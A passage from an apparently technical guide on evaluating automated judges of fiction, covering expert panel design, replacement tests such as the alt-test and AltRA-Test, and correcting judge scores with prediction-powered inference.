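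*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that using fewer items with more responses each can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, also recommend more readers per item. Their data came from people judging whether conversations were safe and whether comments were offensive, and people disagree more about these questions than about translation errors.

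The two sides were mostly measuring different things. Riley and colleagues wanted each system's average, and a second opinion on the same text improves an average less than a new text does. Many readers per text help most when a model has to predict what share of readers hold each opinion, for instance that 70% would find a comment offensive. In Pandita and colleagues' results, some simple comparisons with the majority vote also did best with one rating per item. Fiction divides readers more than translation does, but a developer who only wants to know which system experts prefer on average should still favour more texts over more readers per text. A developer who wants to know whether a judge could replace a reader needs several readers on the same text, because that is the only way to see how often readers agree.

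Choosing the most informative texts can also reduce the number of verdicts needed. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) tested this on translations and summaries. One of its best methods picked inputs for which the systems had produced very different outputs, since near-identical outputs can't show which system is better. The methods needed about 70% of the human ratings to reach the same ranking. This saving is useful, but random selection was already a strong competitor, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on stories.

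A sample chosen to suit ranking is a poor one for measuring a judge's accuracy, because it leaves out ordinary texts. A developer who wants to do both can give every text a known chance of selection, with higher chances for the interesting ones. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes software that sets these chances using the judge's uncertainty. A text with a one-in-ten chance then counts ten times in the results, and one with a one-in-two chance counts twice. Weighting cannot make up for texts that had no chance of selection.

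### Why three readers can't stand for all experts

The readers, like the texts, are only a sample. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 70% of pairs on average, but its agreement with about a third of them is below 62% or above 78%. The table gives the margin of error for the judge's agreement with experts in general, if each reader gets a separate random set of pairs.

| Readers | Pairs per reader | Total verdicts | Margin of error |
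|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 180 | 11 points |
| 12 | 15 | 180 | 8 points |
| 3 | 600 | 1,800 | 9 points |
| 12 | 150 | 1,800 | 5 points |

With three readers, ten times as much reading narrows the margin of error by only two points, and no amount of reading can bring it below nine points. Twelve readers give a narrower margin with a tenth of the reading. The real margin with three readers is wider than the table suggests, because three people are too few to show how much experts differ.

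Many published analyses wrongly treat every verdict as if it came from a different person. Pandita and colleagues measured the effect in data where each person had rated a batch of 20 comments. When their simulation accounted for the batches, several of the measures needed 2,500 ratings to detect a difference that had seemed to need only 500.

A small panel can still support a narrower claim. If a publisher wants an automated judge to match its own three editors, those editors are the whole population of interest, and adding stories will keep improving the estimate. A benchmark presented as a measure of literary quality makes a claim about readers beyond its panel. If its budget covers only three readers, its report should describe them and limit the claim to them.

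### A budget of 75 hours

Suppose a developer hires five experts, and a story takes 15 minutes to read and assess. In a fully overlapping design, every expert reads the same 60 stories, which takes 15 hours each, or 75 hours in total. In a partly overlapping design, only some of the experts read each story. If three experts read each one, the stories can be divided equally among the ten possible trios. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.4 between two experts' scores.

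| Design | Stories | Readers per story | Stories per expert | Total hours | Reliability of a story's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 60 | 5 | 60 | 75 | 0.77 |
| Trios, same stories | 60 | 3 | 36 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Trios, same hours | 100 | 3 | 60 | 75 | 0.67 |

The third design is the best general choice. Each story's score is less reliable than with five readers, but the extra stories make the margin of error on any average about 17% narrower. Every pair of experts still shares 30 stories, enough to measure roughly how well they agree. The 100 stories could be five systems' responses to 20 prompts, with each trio reading all five responses to two of the prompts.

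That arrangement also helps keep the comparison between systems fair. Experts differ in strictness, and if the strictest one read mostly system A's stories, system A would look worse than it is. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend giving the same reader all the systems' outputs for one input. They also advise equal workloads so that no one person's taste dominates.

Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty simulated partial overlap in *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, using very short texts in which people suggested unusual uses for a box or a rope. Having four raters score all 1,000 ideas would take eight hours, and the scores would correlate at 0.83 with the ideas' true quality. Having three raters score each idea and a fourth rater score 20% of them would take 6.2 hours, with a correlation of 0.80. The simulation drew on ratings by just three psychology students,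 so the exact time saved won't carry over to stories, and the researchers advise repeating the simulation for each new kind of rater and task.

Partial overlap makes the analysis a little harder. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* notes that the usual way of calculating one common family of agreement coefficients isn't straightforward when readers have skipped texts. Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even with missing ratings. The second design in the table gives each expert only 36 stories, fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend for a replacement test.

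### Who counts as an expert

Creativity researchers distinguish experts from quasi-experts, such as design students rating furniture, and from laypeople. Forthmann and colleagues note that laypeople can give valid and reliable ratings after suitable preparation, though their evidence comes mostly from short creative tasks. For literary texts, the gap between experts and general readers is probably too wide for training to close. Calderon and colleagues advise using experts wherever possible and reporting their background, training and instructions.

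The panelists should know the kind of writing they will judge, since a poetry editor may be a poor guide to whether a thriller works. If the claim is about experts in general, the panelists should also have varied training, because shared training can make them agree more.

A developer will sometimes have to exclude a reader, and should set the rules for this before seeing any verdicts. *ConSiDERS* suggests attention checks and test items with known answers. Questions about a story's quality have no known answers, but a question about who dies in the second scene will show whether someone read that far. Dropping readers for disagreeing with the rest of the panel raises the agreement figure and makes it meaningless.

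When a project can afford only one true expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that person's verdicts as the standard and recruiting less qualified readers for comparison. The test is whether the automated judge or an ordinary reader comes closer to the expert's verdicts. This is a fair test of a substitute, but it makes one person's taste the standard.

### How the experts should read

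The experts shouldn't know whether a person or a system wrote a text, which system it was, or what verdict the judge gave. In the scientific-laws benchmark, the experts' sheets left out the model's name and the judge's label. For stories, the developer should remove the same clues from the experts' copies as from the judge's, and give every text the same layout. Experienced readers will often recognise AI prose anyway, so it is worth asking them to guess each text's source after they have given all their verdicts. If the judge agrees with them only on texts whose source they guessed correctly, both sets of verdicts may reflect the text's source rather than its quality.

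Each expert needs a different random order. If everyone reads system E's stories last, tiredness will count against system E. Fifteen hours of reading might be ten sessions of 90 minutes, with six stories in each. Stories from the same prompt should go in different sessions, or the fifth story about a lighthouse keeper will seem stale through no fault of its own. (If the aim is to measure how repetitive the systems are, the expert should read those stories together.)

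The experts should record their verdicts before they talk to one another. If the readers defer to the most confident member of the panel, they supply only one opinion, and their high agreement will make the agreement ceiling look higher than it is. A discussion afterwards can still be useful, for instance if one reader took "originality" to refer to plot and another took it to refer to language. The developer should keep both the first verdicts and any revised ones, and use the first to measure agreement.

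Many datasets store only the majority verdict, which hides how the readers split. Calderon and colleagues give the example of offensive language, where the one reader who objects may belong to the group that the text insults. In fiction, a dissenter may be the only reader who noticed that the ending copies a famous story. Keeping every verdict, with a code for each reader, takes little extra work and lets later researchers check whether the same people always agree with each other.

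### Keeping tuning and validation apart

Developers usually improve a judge by comparing its verdicts with an expert's and rewriting its prompt where they differ. They can't use the same texts to measure how good the judge is, because the prompt has been adjusted to fit them. Arawjo observes that tools for building judges rarely separate the texts used to revise the prompt from those used to test the judge, although machine-learning researchers have long kept their test data separate.

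Stories written from the same writing prompt should all go in either the tuning set or the validation sample. If five stories about the lighthouse keeper are in the tuning set and a sixth is in the validation sample, the judge has already been tuned on stories like the sixth. Examples in the judge's prompt count as tuning texts too. Tuning needs less care than validation, so it may be enough for one expert to read 20 extra stories, which takes five hours.

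A developer who edits the rubric after reading the judge's mistakes on the 100 validation stories has used those stories for tuning, and needs new ones to test the edited judge. It therefore makes sense to hold back some stories, along with the experts' verdicts on them, until the judge is final.

### When to check again

Merad and colleagues point out that a system in use keeps changing as users ask for different things, companies update their models, and developers revise their prompts. Whether experts need to read more texts after a change depends on whether it affects the judge or the texts.

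| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, version, prompt or rubric | Run the new judge on the old validation sample and compare it with the existing expert verdicts |
| A new writing system joins the comparison | Have experts read a random sample of its texts |
| The genre, length or language | Draw a new sample, and possibly recruit new experts |
| A writing system has trained on the judge's scores | Have experts read its latest output, and repeat this as training continues |

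The first kind of check takes little extra work because the experts' verdicts on the old stories can be reused. But a developer who tries a dozen new judges on the old sample and keeps the best is tuning on that sample.

If a judge will cover several genres, Calderon and colleagues recommend testing it on each genre separately and reporting how many it passed, because a good average can hide a failure in one genre.

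Repeating a check regularly, like testing many qualities at once, makes a false alarm more likely. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a judge that hasn't changed has a 46% chance of failing at least one check in a year. Merad and colleagues' software includes methods that keep the total risk of a false alarm fixed however many times the developer runs the check. Without such a method, a developer who sees one bad month should have the experts read more stories before replacing the judge.

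## Testing whether a judge can replace a reader

A replacement test checks whether an automated judge agrees with a panel of readers about as well as one more reader would. A publisher with three editors might use it to find out whether a judge could do the work of a fourth. The standard is how well the readers agree with one another, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a kappa of 0.4 is good enough. The standard also reflects how hard the texts are, because the readers judge the same ones.

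### Leaving out one reader at a time

Calderon and colleagues call their procedure the alternative annotator test, or alt-test (an annotator is a person who labels data). The developer leaves out one reader, then compares that reader's verdict on each text, and the judge's, with the verdicts of the remaining readers. For pass marks and preferences, the closer verdict is the one that more of the remaining readers share. For scores, it is the one with the smaller distance:

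distance = √(average of (score − remaining reader's score)²)

Suppose the editor who was left out gives a story 4, the other two give it 6 and 8, and the judge gives it 7. The judge's distance from the other two editors' scores is √((1 + 1)/2), or 1, and the left-out editor's is √((4 + 16)/2), or about 3.2, so the judge is closer.

The developer counts the texts on which the judge was closer, those on which the reader was closer, and the ties. The judge's shortfall is the share of texts on which the reader was closer minus the share on which the judge was closer. The test then checks whether the shortfall is reliably smaller than a margin:

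t = (shortfall − margin) / (s / √n)

n is the number of texts. Each text counts as 1 if the reader was closer, −1 if the judge was closer and 0 for a tie. The standard deviation of these numbers, s, measures how much they vary. A statistics program converts t into a one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this good for the judge if its true shortfall were equal to the margin.

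The margin exists because a judge is much cheaper than a person, so a developer may accept slightly worse verdicts. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the readers are experts, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowd workers recruited online.

The developer repeats the comparison for every reader. Because there are several comparisons, the p-values have to meet a stricter standard than 0.05. The developer sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the p-value in position i, out of m readers, with its own threshold:

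threshold = (i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

With three readers, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The developer finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold, and the judge wins against the reader with that p-value and every reader earlier in the list. To pass, the judge must win against at least half the readers, which here means at least two of the three.

With only two readers, the test just shows which of them the judge resembles more. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend at least three, whose judgments together give some idea of what the wider group thinks. They also advise against using this formula with fewer than 30 texts.

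### The same judge at 60 and 80 stories

Suppose three experts and a judge score stories from 1 to 5. Whichever expert the developer leaves out, the judge is closer to the other two on 20% of stories, the left-out expert is closer on 25%, and they tie on 55%. The margin is 0.2.

| | 60 stories | 80 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Judge closer | 12 | 16 |
| Expert closer | 15 | 20 |
| Tie | 33 | 44 |
| Shortfall | 0.05 | 0.05 |
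| t | −1.72 | −1.99 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Threshold when all three p-values match | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The judge performs equally well in both columns and only the amount of evidence differs, so failing at 60 stories doesn't show that the judge is unfit. Even with 80 stories, if these were its true rates, it would fail slightly more often than it passed because of random variation between samples. It would need about 150 stories to pass four times in five.

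The word "win" can mislead. At 80 stories the judge wins against all three experts only because of the margin, since each expert was closer to the other experts more often than the judge was. With the same proportions, the judge would need about 170 stories to pass with a margin of 0.15 and about 665 with a margin of 0.1. With a margin of 0.05 or less, it could never pass.

Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins on ten datasets. Nearly every judge passed at margins above 0.3 and failed at margins below 0.05. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can therefore often decide whether the judge passes.

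A clearly better judge doesn't need the margin. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, used a combination of several models as the judge and compared it with three legal experts on 50 answers, with a margin of zero. The judge beat all three. In the comparison with one expert, the judge's score was closer to the other two experts' scores on 36 of the 50 answers. So a small expert panel can be enough, at least for a task with reference answers and experts whose scores correlate at 0.70.

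### Judges that pass without reading

The margin of 0.2 is risky for pairwise comparisons of fiction. If the two remaining readers disagree about a pair, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the judge and the third reader always tie. With three readers and no "equally good" option, the judge's shortfall is therefore the third reader's rate of agreement with the other two minus the judge's rate of agreement with them.

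In the excerpt experiment, experts agreed with one another on about 70% of pairs when the AI had received only a prompt. A margin of 0.2 sets the pass mark at 50%, so passing would show little more than that the judge was better than a coin toss.

If the readers agree on only 60% of pairs, a judge that flips a coin is ten points behind them. With 110 pairs and a margin of 0.2, it would pass the test about four times in ten. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, but a margin below 0.1 and more texts when readers agree poorly. For pairwise verdicts on fiction, the advice about poor agreement matters more than the rule for experts.

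Scores have a similar weakness. Suppose the experts' scores follow a bell curve and correlate with one another at 0.4, and a judge gives every story the same score, the panel's overall average. The judge would be closer than the left-out expert on about 54% of stories, because a score in the middle is less likely to be far off than a single expert's score. With 100 stories, the judge would usually pass, even though it can't rank any story above another.

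Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in real data. Experts had rated news summaries for factual consistency and given 89% of them a 5. A judge that always answered 5 would have passed because nearly every text would have been a tie. They suggest giving more weight to texts whose majority verdict is rare, so that the few poor summaries count as much in total as the many good ones. Reporting the judge's correlation with the readers next to the test result would also expose such a judge.

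A judge that ranks the stories exactly as the experts do but scores them all two points higher will also usually fail the test. When only the order matters, Calderon and colleagues suggest replacing every score with the story's position in that rater's ranking before running the test.

### Readers who each see a few texts

Comparing the judge with each reader separately requires a fair number of texts per reader. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on guiding a language model's reasoning, 288 readers each compared ten pairs. Ten pairs per reader was far too few for separate tests, so the paper reported another of Calderon and colleagues' measures, the advantage probability, which is the share of texts on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out reader.

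This number is useful for comparing judges on the same texts, but it is less impressive than it sounds because ties count in the judge's favour. In the worked example it is 75%, even though the experts were closer more often than the judge. If three readers agree with one another on 70% of pairs, a judge that chose by coin flip would score about 73%.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed a test for such panels in *ALTRA-TEST*. All three authors of the original alt-test worked on it. AltRA-Test pools the readers instead of testing them one by one:

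1. Draw a new sample of texts from the original one, allowing repeats, and take three human verdicts on each text.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human verdicts.
3. Replace one verdict on each text, chosen at random, with the judge's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and pass the judge if the second alpha stays within the margin of the first in at least 95% of the samples.

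The margin depends on how much the readers disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so the alpha for the mixed panel has to be above 0.34. If the human alpha is 0.80, it has to be above 0.78. (For panels of more than three, the margin shrinks in proportion, because one judge among ten readers changes alpha less than one among three.)

For pairwise comparisons, this is much stricter than a margin of 0.2 in the alt-test. The table shows how often a judge must agree with a single reader to pass, given unlimited texts, assuming three readers per pair and that each side wins half the time.

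| Two readers agree on | Alt-test, margin 0.2 | Alt-test, margin 0.1 | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 45% | 48% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 89% |

AltRA-Test also rejects the judge that gives every story the average score. If the experts' scores correlate at 0.4, adding that judge to the panel would lower alpha from 0.40 to about 0.20, a much larger drop than the 0.06 allowed.

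### How well AltRA-Test works

Omar and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated readers and judges. Every item had one correct label out of four. Each rater either gave the correct label or, at a set error rate, picked one at random. They could therefore check whether the test accepted judges more accurate than the readers and rejected less accurate ones.

The procedure accepted the better judges 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. It accepted the worse ones about 1% of the time, even with 50 items, which is reassuring because it uses the percentile bootstrap, which can be overconfident in small samples. The pass rates were almost the same whether each reader labelled one item or all of them.

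With only two possible labels, just 82% of the better judges passed the test on 200 items. Pairwise comparisons and pass marks have two labels, so developers who use either should plan for more than 100 texts.

The researchers then ran the test on 20 real datasets with 18 language models, using up to 300 items from each dataset. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. Passing depended more on the task than on the model. Every model that read text passed when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was. In 49 of the 71 passes, the readers' alpha went up when the judge replaced one of them.

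The typical judge that passed with 300 items had needed about 111. That supports the researchers' advice that around 100 items are often enough, but only for judges that would eventually pass. A judge that fails with 100 items might still pass with 300.

One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, has known answers, so the test can also be checked outside the simulations. People label the photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

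The two replacement tests don't always give the same answer. Omar and colleagues compared them in 94 cases, with a margin of 0.1 for the alt-test, and the tests agreed in 68. Overall, AltRA-Test passed 44 judges and the alt-test passed 42, but on a set of possibly ironic messages, AltRA-Test passed nine of eleven judges and the alt-test passed none. On a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, AltRA-Test passed four and the alt-test passed nine. Readers disagreed a lot about both sets, as they do about fiction, so a developer should choose the test before seeing the results.

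### Trying many judges until one passes

Both tests protect against a single judge passing by luck, but neither corrects for the number of judges a developer tries. When Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from several kinds of prompt, passes rose from 71 to 95 of the 201 combinations. The added passes may be due partly to better prompts and partly to luck.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated marking for students' written answers, applied the alt-test to 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and marking criterion. For 90 of the 103 criteria (87%), at least one pairing of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all the combinations did.

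The study presents the 87% as an upper limit. There were about 56 attempts per criterion, so a developer who picks one model and prompt in advance should expect something closer to 42%.

### A pass depends on the panel

Passing the test means the judge agrees with the readers who took part. The judges of five-sentence stories described earlier agreed with general readers rather than experts, so they might well have passed with a panel of general readers but should have failed with a panel of experts.

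Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by recruiting weak readers who are easy to match. They therefore ask researchers to report how well the readers agree. They also describe a version of the test that gives some readers more weight, so that a senior editor's verdicts can count for more than an intern's.

Passing AltRA-Test is meaningless when human readers barely agree with each other, because a judge that answers at random can pass too. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement (alpha) was above 0.1, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. General readers in the excerpt experiment reached only about 0.1 on writing quality, so passing against them would be almost no evidence that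 a judge could replace a reader. The experts reached 0.41 or more.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the panel. If three editors and a judge all give high marks to an ending that copies a famous story, both tests count this as agreement. A bias that only the readers have can also distort the result. Omar and colleagues simulated readers who tended to choose the same wrong answer and judges that didn't. The alt-test accepted judges that were less accurate than the readers 18% of the time, compared with 2% for AltRA-Test.

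Pooling the readers' judgments can also hide the preferences of a minority. In the simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups of readers usually passed, while one that followed a much smaller group rarely did, even if it matched that group very closely. If seven readers on a panel like spare prose and three like ornate prose, the test would favour a judge that rates spare prose higher.

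A developer who knows which group each reader belongs to can run AltRA-Test separately within each group, provided at least three members of that group read every text. Omar and colleagues tried this on the safety conversations, grouping readers by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with the whole panel, but only one passed in all 13 groups.

A judge that makes the panel more consistent is a problem for projects that want to preserve the variety of readers' opinions. For these projects, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which also fails a judge that raises alpha by more than the margin. This version needs far more texts. In simulations, a judge exactly as accurate as the readers passed only 36% of the time with 200 texts and 52% with 300.

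A judge that can replace a reader may still rank writing systems wrongly. The biased judge in the opening section agreed with readers on 67% of pairs but put the wrong system first. If two readers agreed with each other on 70% of those pairs, this judge would pass either test with enough texts. Both tests average over all the texts, so they can miss errors that favour one system.

### Replacement tests and creative writing

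Few researchers have used these tests on creative writing. Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets and Calderon and colleagues' ten contain no fiction or poetry. The closest evidence comes from three datasets in which experts judged the quality of AI text. With no examples in the prompt, some automated judges passed at rating emotional support for teenagers, but none passed at comparing chatbots' answers or rating summaries. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 68% of the chatbot comparisons but didn't win against any of the three experts.

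On the summaries, two judges passed after the researchers added four scored examples to the prompt. When the researchers tested each quality separately, most judges passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. A judge of fiction could likewise replace a reader well on plot but poorly on style.

*CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark of creativity in several fields, uses the alt-test on stories. It started with the 14 yes-or-no story tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues developed and kept only those on which experts agreed with a kappa of at least 0.4 and the judge passed the alt-test. It also dropped two other kinds of question, including a story-writing task, because its human readers found them too subjective to judge.

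This sensibly avoids using a judge where its verdicts are unreliable, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. Only the questions experts agree on remain, and some of what makes a story good may lie in the questions they disagree about. A high score then means that a model writes well in the respects that are easiest to agree on.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), which trains models to retell stories, compared a judge with readers more informally. Three readers and Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 items on four qualities, such as whether the events follow logically. Gemini's scores correlated at 0.44 on average with the median of the three readers' scores, while a single reader's scores correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two.

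Gemini seems to come out ahead, but the comparison slightly favours it because the median of three readers is steadier than the median of two. If medians behave like averages, Gemini's correlation with the median of two readers would have been about 0.40, the same as a person's. That still supports the paper's conclusion that Gemini is a good substitute for one of these readers. However, the comparison isn't a formal test, and with 200 items the correlation on any one quality has a margin of error of more than 0.1.

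The panel described earlier, in which three of five experts read each of 100 stories, could support both tests. AltRA-Test would use all three verdicts on each story. The alt-test would compare the judge with each expert on the 60 stories that expert read, and the judge would have to win against three of the five. With ties on 55% of stories and a margin of 0.2, the judge could pass only if it fell short of each expert by no more than about two percentage points.

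## Correcting judge scores with a few expert labels

A judge that fails a replacement test can still be useful. The developer measures the judge's average error by comparing its scores with expert verdicts, called labels, on a random sample of the texts, then uses that error to correct the overall result. The corrected result estimates the average verdict the panel would have given if it had read every text.

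### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 stories. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects such a figure using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of good stories (those the experts would pass) that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad stories that it fails.

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

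The formula comes from medicine, where researchers have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge passes 70% of stories and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, the true pass rate is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 60%. We can check this with 600 good stories and 400 bad ones. The judge would pass 540 of the good ones and 160 of the bad ones, which makes 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

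This judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than 80% of the stories are good, and too low when more than 80% are. The judge also halves the differences between systems. If 60% of system A's stories are good and 50% of system B's are, it passes 70% of A's and 65% of B's.

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the experts read 50 of the 1,000 stories and pass 30. The judge passes 27 of those 30 and fails 12 of the other 20. The corrected rate is still 60%, but its margin of error is about 22 points. The experts' 50 verdicts alone also give 60%, with a margin of only 14 points. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of stories the experts passed.

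Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be before their correction beats the labels alone. In the best case, half the texts are good and the judge has scored an unlimited number of them. Even then, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad texts must be right on more than 85% of each. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

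### Correcting an average score

Prediction-powered inference works for scores as well as pass-or-fail marks. Suppose a judge gives 300 stories an average of 4.2 out of 5. Experts score a random 40 of them and average 3.4, while the judge averages 4.3 on the same 40. The judge overrates the sample by 0.9, so the corrected average for all 300 is 4.2 − 0.9, or 3.3.

The same calculation can start from the experts' average. The judge scored the 40 stories 0.1 higher on average than the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest and that the experts' 3.4 is a little too high. Subtracting 0.1 gives 3.3. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Lunch*, survey statisticians have long used this calculation under another name.

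A poor judge is a poor guide to whether the sample was better than the rest, so the usual version of the method gives the judge's evidence a weight:

corrected average = experts' average + weight × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction above. The best weight is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the experts' scores and divided by that of the judge's. If the correlation is 0.4 and the standard deviations are 1.0 for the experts and 0.8 for the judge, the weight is 0.4 × 1.0 / 0.8, or 0.5. The corrected average is then 3.4 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 3.35.

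The margin of error for that figure is about 0.29, compared with 0.31 for the experts' 40 scores alone. With a weight of 1, this judge wouldn't have narrowed the margin at all. The judge's 300 scores have a margin of only 0.09, but their average is far too high. Subtracting 0.9 from that average and keeping the 0.09 margin would understate the error, because the 0.9 is itself an estimate from 40 stories.

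The method also does better on the pass marks in the earlier example. The table shows the result each approach gives from the same 1,000 judge verdicts and 50 expert verdicts.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 3 points |
| Experts alone | 60% | 14 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 60% | 22 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 60% | 12 points |

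Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two corrections in large samples, provided the labelled texts are a random sample of the pool.

The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, is more useful when the labels come from a different pool than the stories being scored. Suppose the developer keeps the 50 labels and applies the judge to a new set of stories, of which only 30% are good. The judge passes 55% of them. The correction gives (0.55 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or the correct 30%. Subtracting the judge's old error of ten points would give 45%. But the correction works only if the judge makes each kind of mistake as often as before. Lee and colleagues warn that a change in length or style can alter those rates, and a new system's stories often differ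 in both. They suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long texts, which takes more labels.

### How many labels a judge is worth

The value of a judge depends mainly on the correlation, r, between its scores and the experts'. If experts label n texts out of N, and the developer uses the best weight, the result is as precise as if they had labelled:

effective labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

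| Correlation | 40 labels among 300 texts | 40 labels among 3,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 134 | 199 |

At 15 minutes a story, a judge with a correlation of 0.7 saves the experts about seven and a half hours of reading on the 300 stories, while one with a correlation of 0.3 saves less than an hour. Scoring ten times as many stories with the judge adds little unless the judge is very good.

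*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many expert labels a study needs. When the judge scores far more texts than the experts do, that number falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. If r is 0.5, a study planned with 200 labels would need about 150.

Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In the simulations, correcting a judge with an r² of 0.4 gave, on average, the same precision as having about one and a half times as many expert labels. Recent judges of AI stories have had correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 with readers. At those correlations, expert labels on 40 of 300 texts would give the same precision as 48 to 61 labels without a judge.

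Disagreement among experts also limits the gain. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.4, the agreement ceiling against one of them is 0.63, so even a perfect judge would only just meet Arawjo's recommendation. Having three experts read each story would raise that ceiling, but spreading the same number of readings over more stories is usually better.

Arawjo is stricter, advising developers to have people label every text if those people wouldn't reach a kappa of about 0.6 with one another. In the excerpt experiment, expert readers' agreement on quality exceeded that level for fine-tuned AI text but not for prompted AI text.

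There is also a theoretical limit on how much correction can help when judging the newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, correction can at most double the effective number of expert labels. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller. The proof concerns tasks on which a model can be right or wrong, so it applies to fiction only by analogy. A language model may judge fiction better than it writes it, just as a mediocre novelist can be a good editor.

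### Why good agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run their statistics on its uncorrected scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges that favoured one condition over another when people's scores showed no real difference between them. For scores from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard coefficients, which researchers often call "almost perfect". The false-finding rate fell to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail marks, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but in one setting a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

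Random errors hide a judge's bias, so a judge that makes fewer of them can be more misleading. Suppose experts like two systems' stories equally, but a judge overrates system B's stories by 0.3 points. Suppose also that a developer has 200 stories from each system, and that the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Judge's random error (standard deviation) | Correlation with experts | Chance of a false "significant" difference |
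|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 82% |

The 0.3-point bias is small compared with the differences between individual stories, so it barely lowers the correlation. But it is large compared with the margin of error for the average of 200 stories.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 essays by American students learning English. An imaginary researcher wants to know whether the quality of the writing differs between four topics. The researcher takes sensible precautions, averaging the scores of six models from six companies and giving the models examples that human experts had rated. Two people then score 30 random essays on each topic without knowing which topic is which, and the judges agree with them at a weighted kappa of 0.66. (The weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily.)

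The judges' scores differ significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics also differ significantly. But trained raters scored all 860 essays too, and their scores show no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The judges overrated the essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06.

Prediction-powered inference removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each with a new random choice of essays to label, and the corrected method reported a false difference 3.7% of the time, the same rate as using the human labels alone. The uncorrected analysis reported a false difference every time, because the judges' scores didn't depend on which essays people had labelled.

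A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a second example, with simulated data, a new prompt made written feedback better but shorter, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83. With 15 labels for each version, the corrected estimate of the gain was 1.43 points.

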